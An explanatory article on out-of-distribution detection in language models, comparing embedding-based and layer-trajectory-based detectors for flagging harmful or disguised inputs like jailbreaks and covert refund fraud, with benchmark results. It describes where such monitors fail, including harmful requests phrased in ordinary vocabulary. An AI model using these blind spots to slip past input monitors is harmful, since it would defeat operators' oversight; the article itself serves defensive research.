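# Embedding-based and processing-based signals for out-of-distribution detection in language models

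## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what are the two kinds of signal?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that scores how unusual each input to a machine-learning system is and flags the inputs whose scores pass a threshold. The operator can then withhold the system's answer, ask a person to review the input, or run a slower check. The score measures only how much an input differs from a chosen set of normal examples, so the detector can flag harmless inputs and miss harmful ones.

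Suppose an airline uses a language model for its customer-service chat. Most messages concern refunds, seats and lost bags. One customer asks for a sonnet about a heron, which is easy to spot from its words because almost nobody writes to an airline about sonnets or herons. Another writes, "The card my mother paid with is closed. What does an agent need to hear to send her refund to mine?" This message uses the airline's everyday vocabulary, so if it is an attempt to steal a refund, no single word shows it. It may also come from an honest son, so a flag should only prompt a closer look. If the writer is a thief, the message is a covert-intent input, meaning one that is harmful or manipulative but uses largely the same vocabulary as normal inputs.

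A detector can use two kinds of signal to find such messages. An embedding-based signal measures how far a message's vector, a single list of numbers that summarises the text, lies from the vectors of normal messages. A processing-based signal measures how unusually the model's internal representation of the message changes from one layer of the network to the next. The preprint *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) proposed that the two signals catch different kinds of unusual text, with embedding-based signals catching the sonnet and processing-based signals catching the disguised request.

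### Unusual compared with what?

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes OOD detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution. This definition works well enough for a small classifier trained on film reviews. It helps much less for a language model trained on a large part of the public web, because that data contains many sonnets and many accounts of refund fraud. The sonnet request is odd because it was typed into an airline's chat window.

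The useful definition is relative to a deployment. The operator picks a set of normal inputs, the in-distribution (ID) reference, and an input is OOD if it differs from that reference, whether or not the model saw similar text in pretraining. The reference can be small. Saghir uses between 200 and 250 normal texts for each of the main tasks. Different operators may also need different references. One of those experiments treats world news as normal and sports news as OOD, but a sports desk would want the reverse. Anything in the reference counts as normal, so if it includes last year's chat logs and they contain refund fraud that nobody noticed, this year's fraud will differ less from the reference.

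An OOD detector in this sense learns from normal examples alone. A labelled classifier learns from normal and abnormal examples together, with a label on each, and looks for whatever tells the two groups apart. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained such a classifier on word counts, using 80% of their test data for training and the remaining 20% for evaluation. They called it an oracle and used it to estimate how well any detector could do. An airline cannot build that oracle for a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet. (There is a halfway house, outlier exposure, in which developers add some OOD examples to the training data and hope that the real ones will resemble them.)

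The difference affects how to read the evidence, because a measurement that lets a labelled classifier separate two groups can still fail in a detector. Suppose that normal messages vary widely in length and average about forty words, while every fraudulent message is about forty words long. A labelled classifier can learn that a length near forty words is a sign of fraud. A detector that scores messages by their distance from the average length will rank the fraudulent ones among the most normal.

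### What the model computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, with weights that the model computes afresh for every input; in the models that matter here, a token can draw only on itself and on the tokens before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, and the running total that results is the residual stream. For token $t$ at layer $l$, Saghir writes the two steps as

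$$h_l'^{(t)} = h_l^{(t)} + \mathrm{Attn}_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_l^{(1:t)})\big)^{(t)}$$

$$h_{l+1}^{(t)} = h_l'^{(t)} + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_l'^{(t)})\big)$$

where LN is a normalisation that brings vectors to a standard scale. Only attention moves information between tokens. In the refund message, any link between "her refund" and "mine" has to come about through attention, though the MLPs can then work on the result.

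Because every step is an addition, a token's final hidden state equals its starting vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs. The endpoint embedding, one common embedding-based signal, is the average of these final-layer hidden states over the tokens of the input. Other embedding-based signals use the vector from an earlier layer or from a separate encoder, a model built to turn texts into vectors. Processing-based signals come from the trajectory, which is the sequence of hidden states from the first layer to the last.

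The two signals are not fully independent, because the endpoint embedding is itself a product of all the processing. It keeps the sum of the updates but loses the separate terms, so the case for processing-based detection depends on those terms carrying useful information that the sum has lost. Practical trajectory scores also discard a lot of information. Saghir's score, the trajectory radius, reduces the trajectory to nine numbers and measures their distance from the ID reference.

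### How to grade a detector

Detectors are usually graded by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. For example, if two ID messages score 1 and 3 and two OOD messages score 2 and 4, there are four OOD-ID pairs. The OOD message scores higher in three of them (2 against 1, 4 against 1, 4 against 3) and lower in one (2 against 3), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. If the OOD message that scored 2 had scored 3 instead, it would have tied with an ID message, and the AUROC would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

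AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about practical use. In practice, an operator has to set a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. The false positive rate at 95% detection measures this more directly. It is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of OOD inputs. In the four-message example, reaching 95% means catching both unusual messages, which requires lowering the threshold to 2. The detector then also flags one of the two normal messages, which scored 3, so the false positive rate is 50%.

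Even a much lower false positive rate can be too high when unusual inputs are rare. If 20 of 10,000 messages are OOD, a detector with a 10% false positive rate at 95% detection catches 19 of them but also flags 998 normal messages, so fewer than one in fifty flagged messages is OOD.

AUROC also depends on the direction of the score. Multiplying all four scores in the example by −1 leaves the unusual message with the higher score in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC becomes 0.25. In general, reversing a score with AUROC $A$ gives $1-A$, because the order of every untied pair reverses and ties stay ties.

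A score with an AUROC of 0.25 therefore carries information, since flipping it would give 0.75, but as an alarm it is worse than a coin toss because it sends reviewers to the wrong messages. Finding out that a score needs flipping requires labelled OOD examples, which are unavailable when a detector is fitted on normal inputs. Saghir defines separability as the larger of $A$ and $1-A$. It uses whichever direction scores better, so it can never fall below 0.5. A test of a detector has to fix the direction before the evaluation, so that a larger score always means more unusual.

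Papers differ on whether a high or a low score marks an input as out-of-distribution. Arora and colleagues flag an input when its score falls below the threshold, because their scores measure how normal a text is. Saghir flags high scores, and so had to negate the scores of two published methods, CED and D²HScore, because the original scores measure confidence.

### Changes of background and changes of class

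The sonnet and the suspicious refund differ from normal traffic in different ways, and the standard terms for these differences come from Arora and colleagues. They assume a task with labels, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and divide a text's features into two groups. Semantic features vary with the label, while background features, such as genre or formality, do not. A background shift is a change mainly in the background features, and a semantic shift is a change mainly in the semantic ones.

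Their example of a background shift is the move from film reviews to book reviews. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" still appear, but "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift happens when an input belongs to a class the system has never had to handle, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a dialogue system for booking flights. When both shifts happen at once, they classify the case by whichever is more prominent. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) later adopted this division. It pairs film reviews with reviews of commercial products as a background shift, and for semantic shift it uses new classes from the task that the normal data comes from.

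The split matters because a score can be blind to one of the two by construction. Consider a detector that reads the confidence of an ordinary classifier and flags inputs on which that confidence is low. The confidence estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given text $x$. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background ones. If the two are independent of each other, then

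$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. Suppose the airline has a classifier that sorts messages into refunds, seats and baggage. An ideal classifier will still label a refund request in rhyming couplets as a refund with full confidence, so a confidence-based detector doesn't flag it. A score based on the probability of the whole text responds to both kinds of feature, so harmless changes of style can trigger the detector. The algebra requires the two kinds of feature to be cleanly separated, which Arora and colleagues say they assume for simplicity.

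They also leave out inputs that belong to a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. That assumption was reasonable for the classifiers of 2021, but it fits a public chat window less well. The sonnet request is one of the inputs they would leave out.

The term "semantic" can mislead, because a change of topic can be either a background shift or a semantic shift, depending on the labels. Moving from films to books is a background shift when the labels are positive and negative, while moving from world news to sports is a semantic shift when the labels are the topics themselves. The distinction also doesn't depend on how much the vocabulary changes. Sports news brings a new class and new words together, while the disguised refund request expresses a new intent in familiar words.

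### The two-pathway hypothesis

The first version of Saghir's preprint arranges detection tasks along a "vocabulary-transparency spectrum", according to how much the words of an OOD input reveal that it is OOD. Sports stories among world news are near the transparent end. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safety rules, are towards the opaque end because they can consist of ordinary words in an unusual arrangement.

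The hypothesis is that embedding-based signals work best when vocabulary is transparent, meaning the words reveal that an input is out of distribution, and processing-based signals work best when it is opaque. If that is right, the better signal should change somewhere between the two extremes. An operator could then use embeddings to detect inputs with telltale vocabulary, such as a sonnet, and the processing trajectory to detect inputs whose wording looks ordinary, such as a thief's request.

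The "pathways" also refer to parts of the network. Odd structure should show up mostly in attention, because attention relates the words of a text to one another, and it should be concentrated in a limited number of places, while odd content should show up mostly in the MLPs, spread over many units. This second claim could be false even if the first is true, because a trajectory score might work well for reasons unrelated to a split between attention and MLPs.

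Two problems are apparent before any experiment. First, the spectrum predicts something only if tasks are placed on it by a measure of vocabulary. Placing them by which detector won would be circular. Second, some harmful text may be unusual in neither way. Saghir treats toxic chat messages and hate speech as boundary cases, arguing that what is wrong with them depends more on norms of conduct than on statistical regularities. An insult can use common words in a common sentence, so it isn't obvious how either kind of signal would detect it. The airline's refund thief may belong in the same group.

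Saghir, the sole author, posted the first version on 30 April 2026. Its main experiments use Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 0.6 billion parameters, and its further checks use models with up to 7 billion, which is small by current standards. A revision followed later that year under the present title. The revised abstract no longer mentions two pathways and focuses on whether features that distinguish two groups of inputs also rank the right group as more unusual. The new results remove much of the support for the original division of labour.

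## How do embedding-based detectors work?

If the two-pathway hypothesis is right, an embedding-based detector should catch inputs like the sonnet request. The developer first passes every message in the ID reference through an encoder, which produces one vector per token. Pooling then combines each message's token vectors into a single vector, most simply by averaging them. These pooled vectors describe normal traffic, and the developer can store them as they are or summarize them with a mean and a covariance matrix. The detector encodes and pools each new message in the same way and flags it if its vector is too far from the reference.

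The detector needs a threshold for what counts as "too far". *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to set the threshold so that 95% of normal texts not used in the fitting pass. The airline can do this without any examples of fraud, and it knows in advance to expect about 500 false alarms for every 10,000 normal messages. However, the airline can't learn from this how much fraud the detector will catch.

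### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector $z$ lies from the reference mean $\mu$, after scaling each direction by how much normal texts vary in it. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the reference vectors,

$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the reference embeddings have mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation. In Euclidean distance, the point (4, 0) is farther from the mean than (2, 2), at 4 against about 2.83. In Mahalanobis distance, (2, 2) is farther, at $\sqrt{4/4+4/1}\approx 2.24$ against $\sqrt{16/4}=2$. Normal texts vary more in the first coordinate, so a value of 4 there is only two standard deviations from the mean.

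The scaling can greatly affect detection. In an illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.733 with Euclidean distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings.

The other common choice is the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance, which ignores the mean and looks at the closest reference texts. If $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest reference vector, then

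$$d_k(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z-z_{(i)}\rVert.$$

Mahalanobis distance and k-NN distance can disagree badly when normal traffic forms separate clusters. Suppose refund messages sit at −5 and −4 on a line and baggage messages sit at 4 and 5. The mean is 0, so a message at 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance even though no normal message is near it. Its k-NN distance with $k=2$ is 4, compared with 0.5 for a message at 4.5.

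The Mahalanobis distance also needs enough reference texts to estimate $\Sigma$, which has 524,800 distinct entries for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse unless the developer adds a small constant to its diagonal or shortens the vectors first. The k-NN distance doesn't require $\Sigma$, but it weights a step in any direction equally, whether normal texts vary widely in that direction or hardly vary.

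### Why pretrained embeddings looked nearly sufficient

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) helped make the Mahalanobis distance a standard tool for text. Detectors of that period usually pooled by taking the final-layer vector of CLS, a marker token at the start of the text, from a model already fine-tuned (trained further) on a classification task. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* re-ran this baseline on four reference datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.967, against 0.917 for a detector based on the classifier's confidence. Most of the dataset pairs in that comparison came from different tasks, such as film reviews against newsgroup posts, so the texts differed in almost every way.

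The subtitle of *Is Fine-Tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) calls pretrained models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection. As Ganguly and colleagues summarise the finding, a pretrained model already places each domain in its own clean cluster. Fine-tuning for a task breaks up the clusters, leaving gaps where OOD texts can go undetected. This makes sense for a sentiment classifier, because its training rewards separating praise from complaint but not separating texts about films from texts about books. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion.

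Fine-tuning doesn't always make detection worse, however. One of the encoders in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* is SimCSE, which learns sentence vectors without labels. Fine-tuning raised its error rate from 0% to 19.6% when the reference was newsgroup posts, but cut it from 62.7% to 2.7% when the reference was a set of short factual questions.

That paper also found that the fine-tuned model still held much of the lost separation, but outside the vector that detectors used. Averaging over all tokens and layers raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.976 when the reference data was short film-review sentences and the OOD texts were full-length film reviews. When the OOD texts were new classes from the same news source, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.838. Some of the larger gain may come from the difference in text length. A small classifier trained to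 predict a sentence's length from its vector was right 49% of the time with the CLS vector and 91% of the time with the average over all tokens and layers.

### T3: a reference made only of safe prompts

Catching harmful requests is very different from separating newsgroup posts from film reviews. Trust The Typical (T3) is the most ambitious recent attempt to catch them with embeddings alone. Ganguly and colleagues fit it only to safe prompts, and it treats departures from them as potential threats.

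T3 passes each text through three general-purpose encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales every vector to length 1. For each encoder, it then computes four neighbourhood measures. Two of them use a ball around each reference text, just large enough to reach that text's $k$-th nearest reference neighbour. Density is the number of these balls that contain the new text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts. Precision is 1 if any ball contains the new text and 0 otherwise.

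For the other two measures, recall and coverage, T3 draws a ball around the new text that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other inputs under test. Recall is the share of reference texts inside this ball. Coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero, just as precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero.

T3 computes twelve numbers per text by applying four measures with each of three encoders. To learn their normal values, it splits the safe reference in half and measures one half against the other. It then fits a density model to the results. This model is either a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. A text gets a high score if its twelve numbers are improbable under the model.

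The reference set holds about 40,000 prompts. The main text lists three sources, the instruction collections Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, and an appendix adds Anthropic's hh-rlhf. This last source is an odd choice for a reference set meant to contain only safe examples, because Ganguly and colleagues themselves report that its preferred replies contain extensive toxic content, including lists of profanities.

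The one-class SVM performs well on toxicity but unevenly on adversarial prompts. The third column gives the best AUROC among the safety models, commercial services and older OOD methods in the same comparison.

| Benchmark | T3 AUROC | Best other AUROC | T3 reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity* | | | |
| CivilComments | 0.97 | 0.97 (Perspective API) | 17.2% |
| Davidson | 0.99 | 0.98 (Perspective API) | 3.5% |
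| HASOC | 0.96 | 0.95 (Perspective API) | 18.6% |
| HatEval | 0.99 | 0.94 (Perspective API) | 4.1% |
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.92 (Perspective API) | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.97 | 0.94 (Perspective API) | 16.7% |
| *Adversarial* | | | |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 0.89 (OpenAI Omni) | 17.3% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 0.85 (DuoGuard) | 87.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 (Llama Guard) | 58.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 (OpenAI Omni) | 45.4% |
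| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76 | 0.88 (OpenAI Omni) | 68.0% |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 0.84 (DuoGuard) | 87.6% |

The Gaussian mixture does better on some adversarial sets, with AUROCs of 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.83 on MaliciousInstruct, but T3 still has the highest AUROC on only two of the six. T3's advertised 37-fold cut in false positives on OffensEval compares its rate of 2.0% with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier. The cut is about 26-fold compared with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer with a rate of 51.7%.

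The false positive rates in the last column most likely give the share of harmful texts that get through when 95% of safe texts pass. Ganguly and colleagues define the rate in the usual way, as the share of safe texts flagged when 95% of harmful texts are detected, but their figures fit the reverse definition. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic test items, the Gaussian mixture has a rate of 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. A smaller test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts has a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The AUROC values don't depend on which definition was used.

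A bigger worry for a deployment is that a message's recall and coverage depend on the other messages in the test batch. Suppose three reference messages lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, $k=1$, and a strange message arrives at 6. If the only other test message is at 2.5, the ball around the strange message has radius 3.5 and contains the reference message at 3, so its coverage is 1. If a second strange message then arrives at 6.2, the ball around the first shrinks to radius 0.2 and the first one's coverage drops to 0.

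More generally, recall and coverage can reveal many unusual inputs in a batch, but they carry no information about a single one. Ganguly and colleagues prove that when all $n$ test texts come from the same distribution as the reference, the expected recall is $k/n$. A given reference text is equally likely to take any rank among the $n$ distances to the new text, so it has a $k/n$ chance of being among the $k$ closest. The same argument applies to one strange text in an otherwise normal batch, because the normal test texts and the reference texts are still interchangeable, so its expected recall is also $k/n$.

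The benchmarks contain up to 10,000 harmful texts each. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the reported false positive rate rose from about 1–2% to about 20–35%, while the AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. These weaker results are the better guide for an airline that sees a handful of frauds among thousands of messages.

### Harm, or just a different dataset?

In the main tests, the safe texts come from instruction collections and the harmful ones come from other sources, mostly social-media posts for the toxicity benchmarks. The two groups therefore differ in genre as well as harmfulness. "List three uses for vinegar" differs in genre from a tweet, whether or not the tweet is hateful. A detector that had learned only to recognise instructions would do well on these tests. It would also flag every friendly tweet, but this would not affect its score because the tests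 contain no friendly tweets.

Several of the results fit this explanation uncomfortably well. T3's AUROC on toxic prompts in fourteen languages stays between 0.977 and 0.982, which Ganguly and colleagues read as evidence that harm leaves the same geometric trace in every language. Harmless Japanese prompts might look just as unusual to a detector whose reference they describe as English, and only a test with such prompts could separate the two readings. On WildGuardMix, where T3 reaches an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part, the test counts a prompt as OOD if it is harmful or if it is adversarial in form, so T3 gets credit for flagging some prompts that are harmless. And the adversarial benchmarks, which consist largely of requests to an assistant and so resemble the reference in genre, are where T3 mostly does worse. (They may also just be harder. AdvBench, at 0.96, is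 an exception either way.)

Two tests draw the reference text and the OOD text from the same source. The first uses hh-rlhf, with the replies that human raters preferred as the reference and the replies they rejected as OOD. No method does much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity in the preferred replies and note that the paired replies have a cosine similarity above 0.95, meaning that their vectors point in almost the same direction. A rejected reply may just be less helpful than the preferred one, which makes the test hard, so the failure doesn't show that T3 detects only genre.

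OR-Bench is the more useful one because its reference and OOD texts are both prompts from the same benchmark. The reference consists of 3,500 safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, and the OOD texts are toxic prompts. T3 reaches an AUROC of 0.93, level with DuoGuard and above the 0.75 to 0.79 of the better distance-based methods adapted from image detection. The two subsets may still differ in how they were produced, but not as much as tweets differ from instructions. Dataset differences could therefore explain much of the 0.96–0.99 range without explaining all of T3's signal.

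A small test with 46 harmful prompts is relevant to the refund thief example. The prompts come from HILL, an attack that rewrites a harmful demand as an innocent-looking study question, and T3 separated them from ordinary Dolly instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. This result is impressive if T3 is detecting the hidden intent, but it may instead be detecting the study-question format. Testing T3 on questions from real students would show which.

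Plain distances do much worse than T3 on its main benchmarks. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B vectors, k-NN distance has an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 on toxicity and 0.22 to 0.67 on the adversarial sets. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73 on toxicity and 0.22 to 0.54 on the adversarial sets. Where the AUROC is below 0.5, harmful prompts tended to lie closer to the reference than safe ones.

### What averaging discards

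All of these detectors compress a text into one vector before they measure anything. If that vector is an average of the token vectors, a change in only a few tokens has little effect on it. For example, if one token in a forty-token message has a vector 8 units away from its usual place, the average moves by only 0.2 units.

Averaging can also erase a difference completely. Hofmann and colleagues construct a case in which every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can distinguish them, even though their individual tokens are clearly different.

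Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a learned vector $w$ and a sharpness setting $\beta$, the pooled vector is

$$\bar z=\sum_{s} a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_s)}{\sum_{r}\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_r)}.$$

With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$ in the example, the products $w^\top z_s$ for a normal text are 2 and −2, so the first token gets about 98% of the weight and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). For an OOD text, both products are 0, so the weights are equal and the pooled vector is (0, 0). Projected onto $w$, the pooled vectors give about 1.93 and 0, so the two texts no longer overlap.

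AP-OOD uses many such vectors $w_j$. For each one, it pools the new text and all the reference tokens in the same way, then squares the difference between their projections onto $w_j$. The sum of these squares is the distance. Training adjusts the $w_j$ so that normal texts are close to the reference. A penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every text look normal. The method can use OOD examples but doesn't need them. When $\beta=0$, all the weights are equal, and if there are also as many vectors as embedding dimensions, the formula becomes the Mahalanobis distance on the plain average, which the older detector uses.

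Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news. OOD inputs can visibly degrade such a model's output, and an earlier study found that it tended to summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". With CNN and Daily Mail articles as the OOD texts, AP-OOD achieved an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance. Across four OOD datasets, the mean AUROC rose from 0.884 to 0.989. The mean false positive rate was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method. This rate appears to be the share of OOD texts accepted when 95% of normal texts pass.

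AP-OOD's gain was smaller on English-to-French translation. Its mean AUROC on input embeddings was 0.748, compared with 0.710 for both k-NN and Mahalanobis distance, and it still missed 75% of OOD texts. On legal texts, with output embeddings, AP-OOD scored 0.574, below k-NN's 0.650.

These tests cover changes of publisher, genre and subject, so they don't show whether learned pooling would help detect a disguised refund request. AP-OOD also used 100,000 reference texts for training, whereas an operator may have only a few hundred from which to learn the pooling.

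### Is distance the right quantity?

A distance score ranks texts as more unusual the farther they are from the reference, but in high dimensions this fails even in a textbook case. If an embedding has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, the typical distance from the mean is $\sqrt{1024}=32$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all normal texts therefore lie in a thin shell far from the centre. A text at the centre would be unlike any of them, but the distance score would rank it as the most normal. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 Alpaca embeddings closely follow this pattern. T3 takes its name from this idea of a typical region, and its density model can detect neighbourhood counts that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

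CED, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the embedding of the target text with those of two groups of texts, called oracle and auxiliary. The second group provides a contrast, because a single distance can't show whether a text is far from normal traffic in particular or far from every kind of text, as a badly garbled message may be. Saghir tests an adaptation, CED-1C, which builds its score from one-class versions of CED's distances and keeps most of its AUROC on spam after length matching.

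Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that any feature-based method mistakes being far away in feature space for being out of distribution. An encoder arranges texts by whatever its training rewarded, which may differ from what the operator cares about. A legitimate claim for a lost cello may land far from other baggage claims, while a fraudulent refund request may land among the honest ones. Li and colleagues hold that the resulting errors are irreducible, and that larger models, more data and outlier exposure don't remove the mismatch. They also find that density estimation has fundamental limits of its own.

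They mainly criticize detectors that use the features of supervised models trained on the in-distribution data. That description fits the fine-tuned classifiers of 2021 better than it fits T3. A general-purpose encoder isn't trained to collapse texts onto a small set of labels, and the history of fine-tuning suggests that this helps, but it answers only part of the objection. Ganguly and colleagues themselves conclude that OOD-based safety methods work when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space and fail when the regions overlap. They suggest passing cases near the boundary to a slower method that reasons about intent.

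## How do processing-based detectors work?

An endpoint embedding gives a text's position after the last layer, but not the path it took through the layers. Processing-based detectors rely on the idea that two inputs can take different paths and still end near the same point.

Suppose the airline's developer measures, after each of four layers, how far a message's average hidden state lies from the average for normal messages at that layer. An ordinary refund request gives distances of 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a suspicious one gives 3, 8, 2 and 5. Both end at 5, so a detector that uses only the last layer scores them equally. The ordinary request's distance changes by 1, 0 and 1 between layers, an average of 0.67. The suspicious request's distance changes by 5, 6 and 3, an average of 4.67, so a detector that scores the average change gives it a much higher score.

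These numbers are invented, and a thief's message may not take the bumpier path. Researchers disagree about what to measure along the path, and even about whether more movement is a bad sign.

### BLOOD: how sharply a layer responds

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) introduced an early detector, BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. It measures how sensitive each layer is to small changes in its input. They hypothesised that, during training, a model learns to transform normal texts smoothly from one level of abstraction to the next, and that unusual texts don't fit these learned transformations.

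To see what "smoothly" means here, take a hidden state, nudge it slightly, and pass both versions through the next layer. If the two results stay close together, the step is smooth. If they land far apart, it is sharp. The Jacobian matrix $J_l$ collects these sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ in the new hidden state changes with number $j$ in the old one. BLOOD's score for a layer is the sum of the squared entries,

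$$\phi_l(x)=\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial (h_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2,$$

and a larger sum marks the text as more unusual.

If a toy layer has the Jacobian $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, its score is the sum of the squared entries, $1+4+0+1=6$. Computing every entry is too slow for a real layer, so Jelenić and colleagues estimate the sum. They draw two random vectors $v$ and $w$ with entries of mean 0 and variance 1, then compute $(w^\top J_l v)^2$, which equals the sum on average. In the toy layer, if the random entries are all +1 or −1, this estimate is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 half the time and 16 a quarter of the time. The mean is 6, but a single estimate can be far off, so BLOOD averages 50.

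This quantity differs from the distance changes in the opening example. A layer that shifted every hidden state by the same large amount would get the same score as a layer that did nothing, because neither stretches the space around a text.

Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two encoder models that they fine-tuned as classifiers on eight datasets, including film reviews, news and patents. The OOD texts came from a large and varied general corpus. BLOOD outperformed the other methods that need only the model's weights, and some that need more, with larger gains on the more complex datasets. It also detected background shifts better than semantic shifts. These results are now history, since they concern small classifiers and not the models behind today's chat services, but the design has a lasting practical attraction. It can score texts with a third-party model whose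 training data nobody outside the developer has seen. (The operator still needs some normal messages to set a threshold.)

In the BLOOD paper's analysis, fine-tuning mostly changed the part of the representation space that normal texts occupy, and smoothed the steps between layers there. It largely left the rest alone, except on harder tasks, where the steps for OOD texts became sharper. BLOOD's signal therefore depends on the model having been fine-tuned on the normal data. An airline that runs a general-purpose model without further training on its own messages has much less reason to expect a difference in smoothness between normal and OOD texts.

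### TV-Score: same answer, different path

Mathematics best motivates the idea of different paths to one endpoint, because very different questions can share an answer. For example, both $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ equal 4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, call this crowding of answers "pattern collapse". On average, 98.9% of the tokens in their samples of mathematical answers repeated a token type already present, compared with 66.4% for translations and 63.2% for summaries.

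Embedding the question doesn't reliably help either. With the sentence encoder SimCSE, "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?" but only 0.65 to "8-0+9=?", which is the same kind of sum.

Their detector, TV-Score (for trajectory volatility), uses the answer that the model generates. At each layer $l$ it averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens into a vector $y_l$. Normal examples supply a mean and covariance for that layer, and hence a squared Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ for the new answer. These distances give the score

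$$S=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lvert f_l-f_{l-1}\rvert.$$

This is the calculation from the opening example, with squared Mahalanobis distances in place of the invented ones.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on 360 arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset. Their OOD problems came from five branches of mathematics, such as geometry and precalculus (the far shift), and from five other sets of mostly elementary word problems (the near shift). The baselines include Mahalanobis distance on embeddings of the question or the answer, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model.

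| Model and shift | TV-Score AUROC | Question embedding | Answer embedding | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, far | 0.988 | 0.759 | 0.749 | 0.856 |
| Llama2-7B, near | 0.926 | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.594 |
| GPT2-XL, far | 0.935 | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.808 |
| GPT2-XL, near | 0.949 | 0.832 | 0.793 | 0.737 |

The score outperforms the embedding distances by large margins. A smoothed version was less dependable. Its AUROC on Llama2-7B's near shift was only 0.570, even though the best of five smoothing settings was reported for each case.

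Wang and colleagues also looked at where the paths of normal and OOD problems diverge. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the average hidden state changed only slightly from layer to layer until about layer 20. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again for normal problems while staying larger for OOD problems. They read this as a sign that the model had largely finished its reasoning on the normal problems. Their theorem is less persuasive, because it treats the vectors at different layers as independent draws, whereas each hidden state in a transformer is the previous one plus an update.

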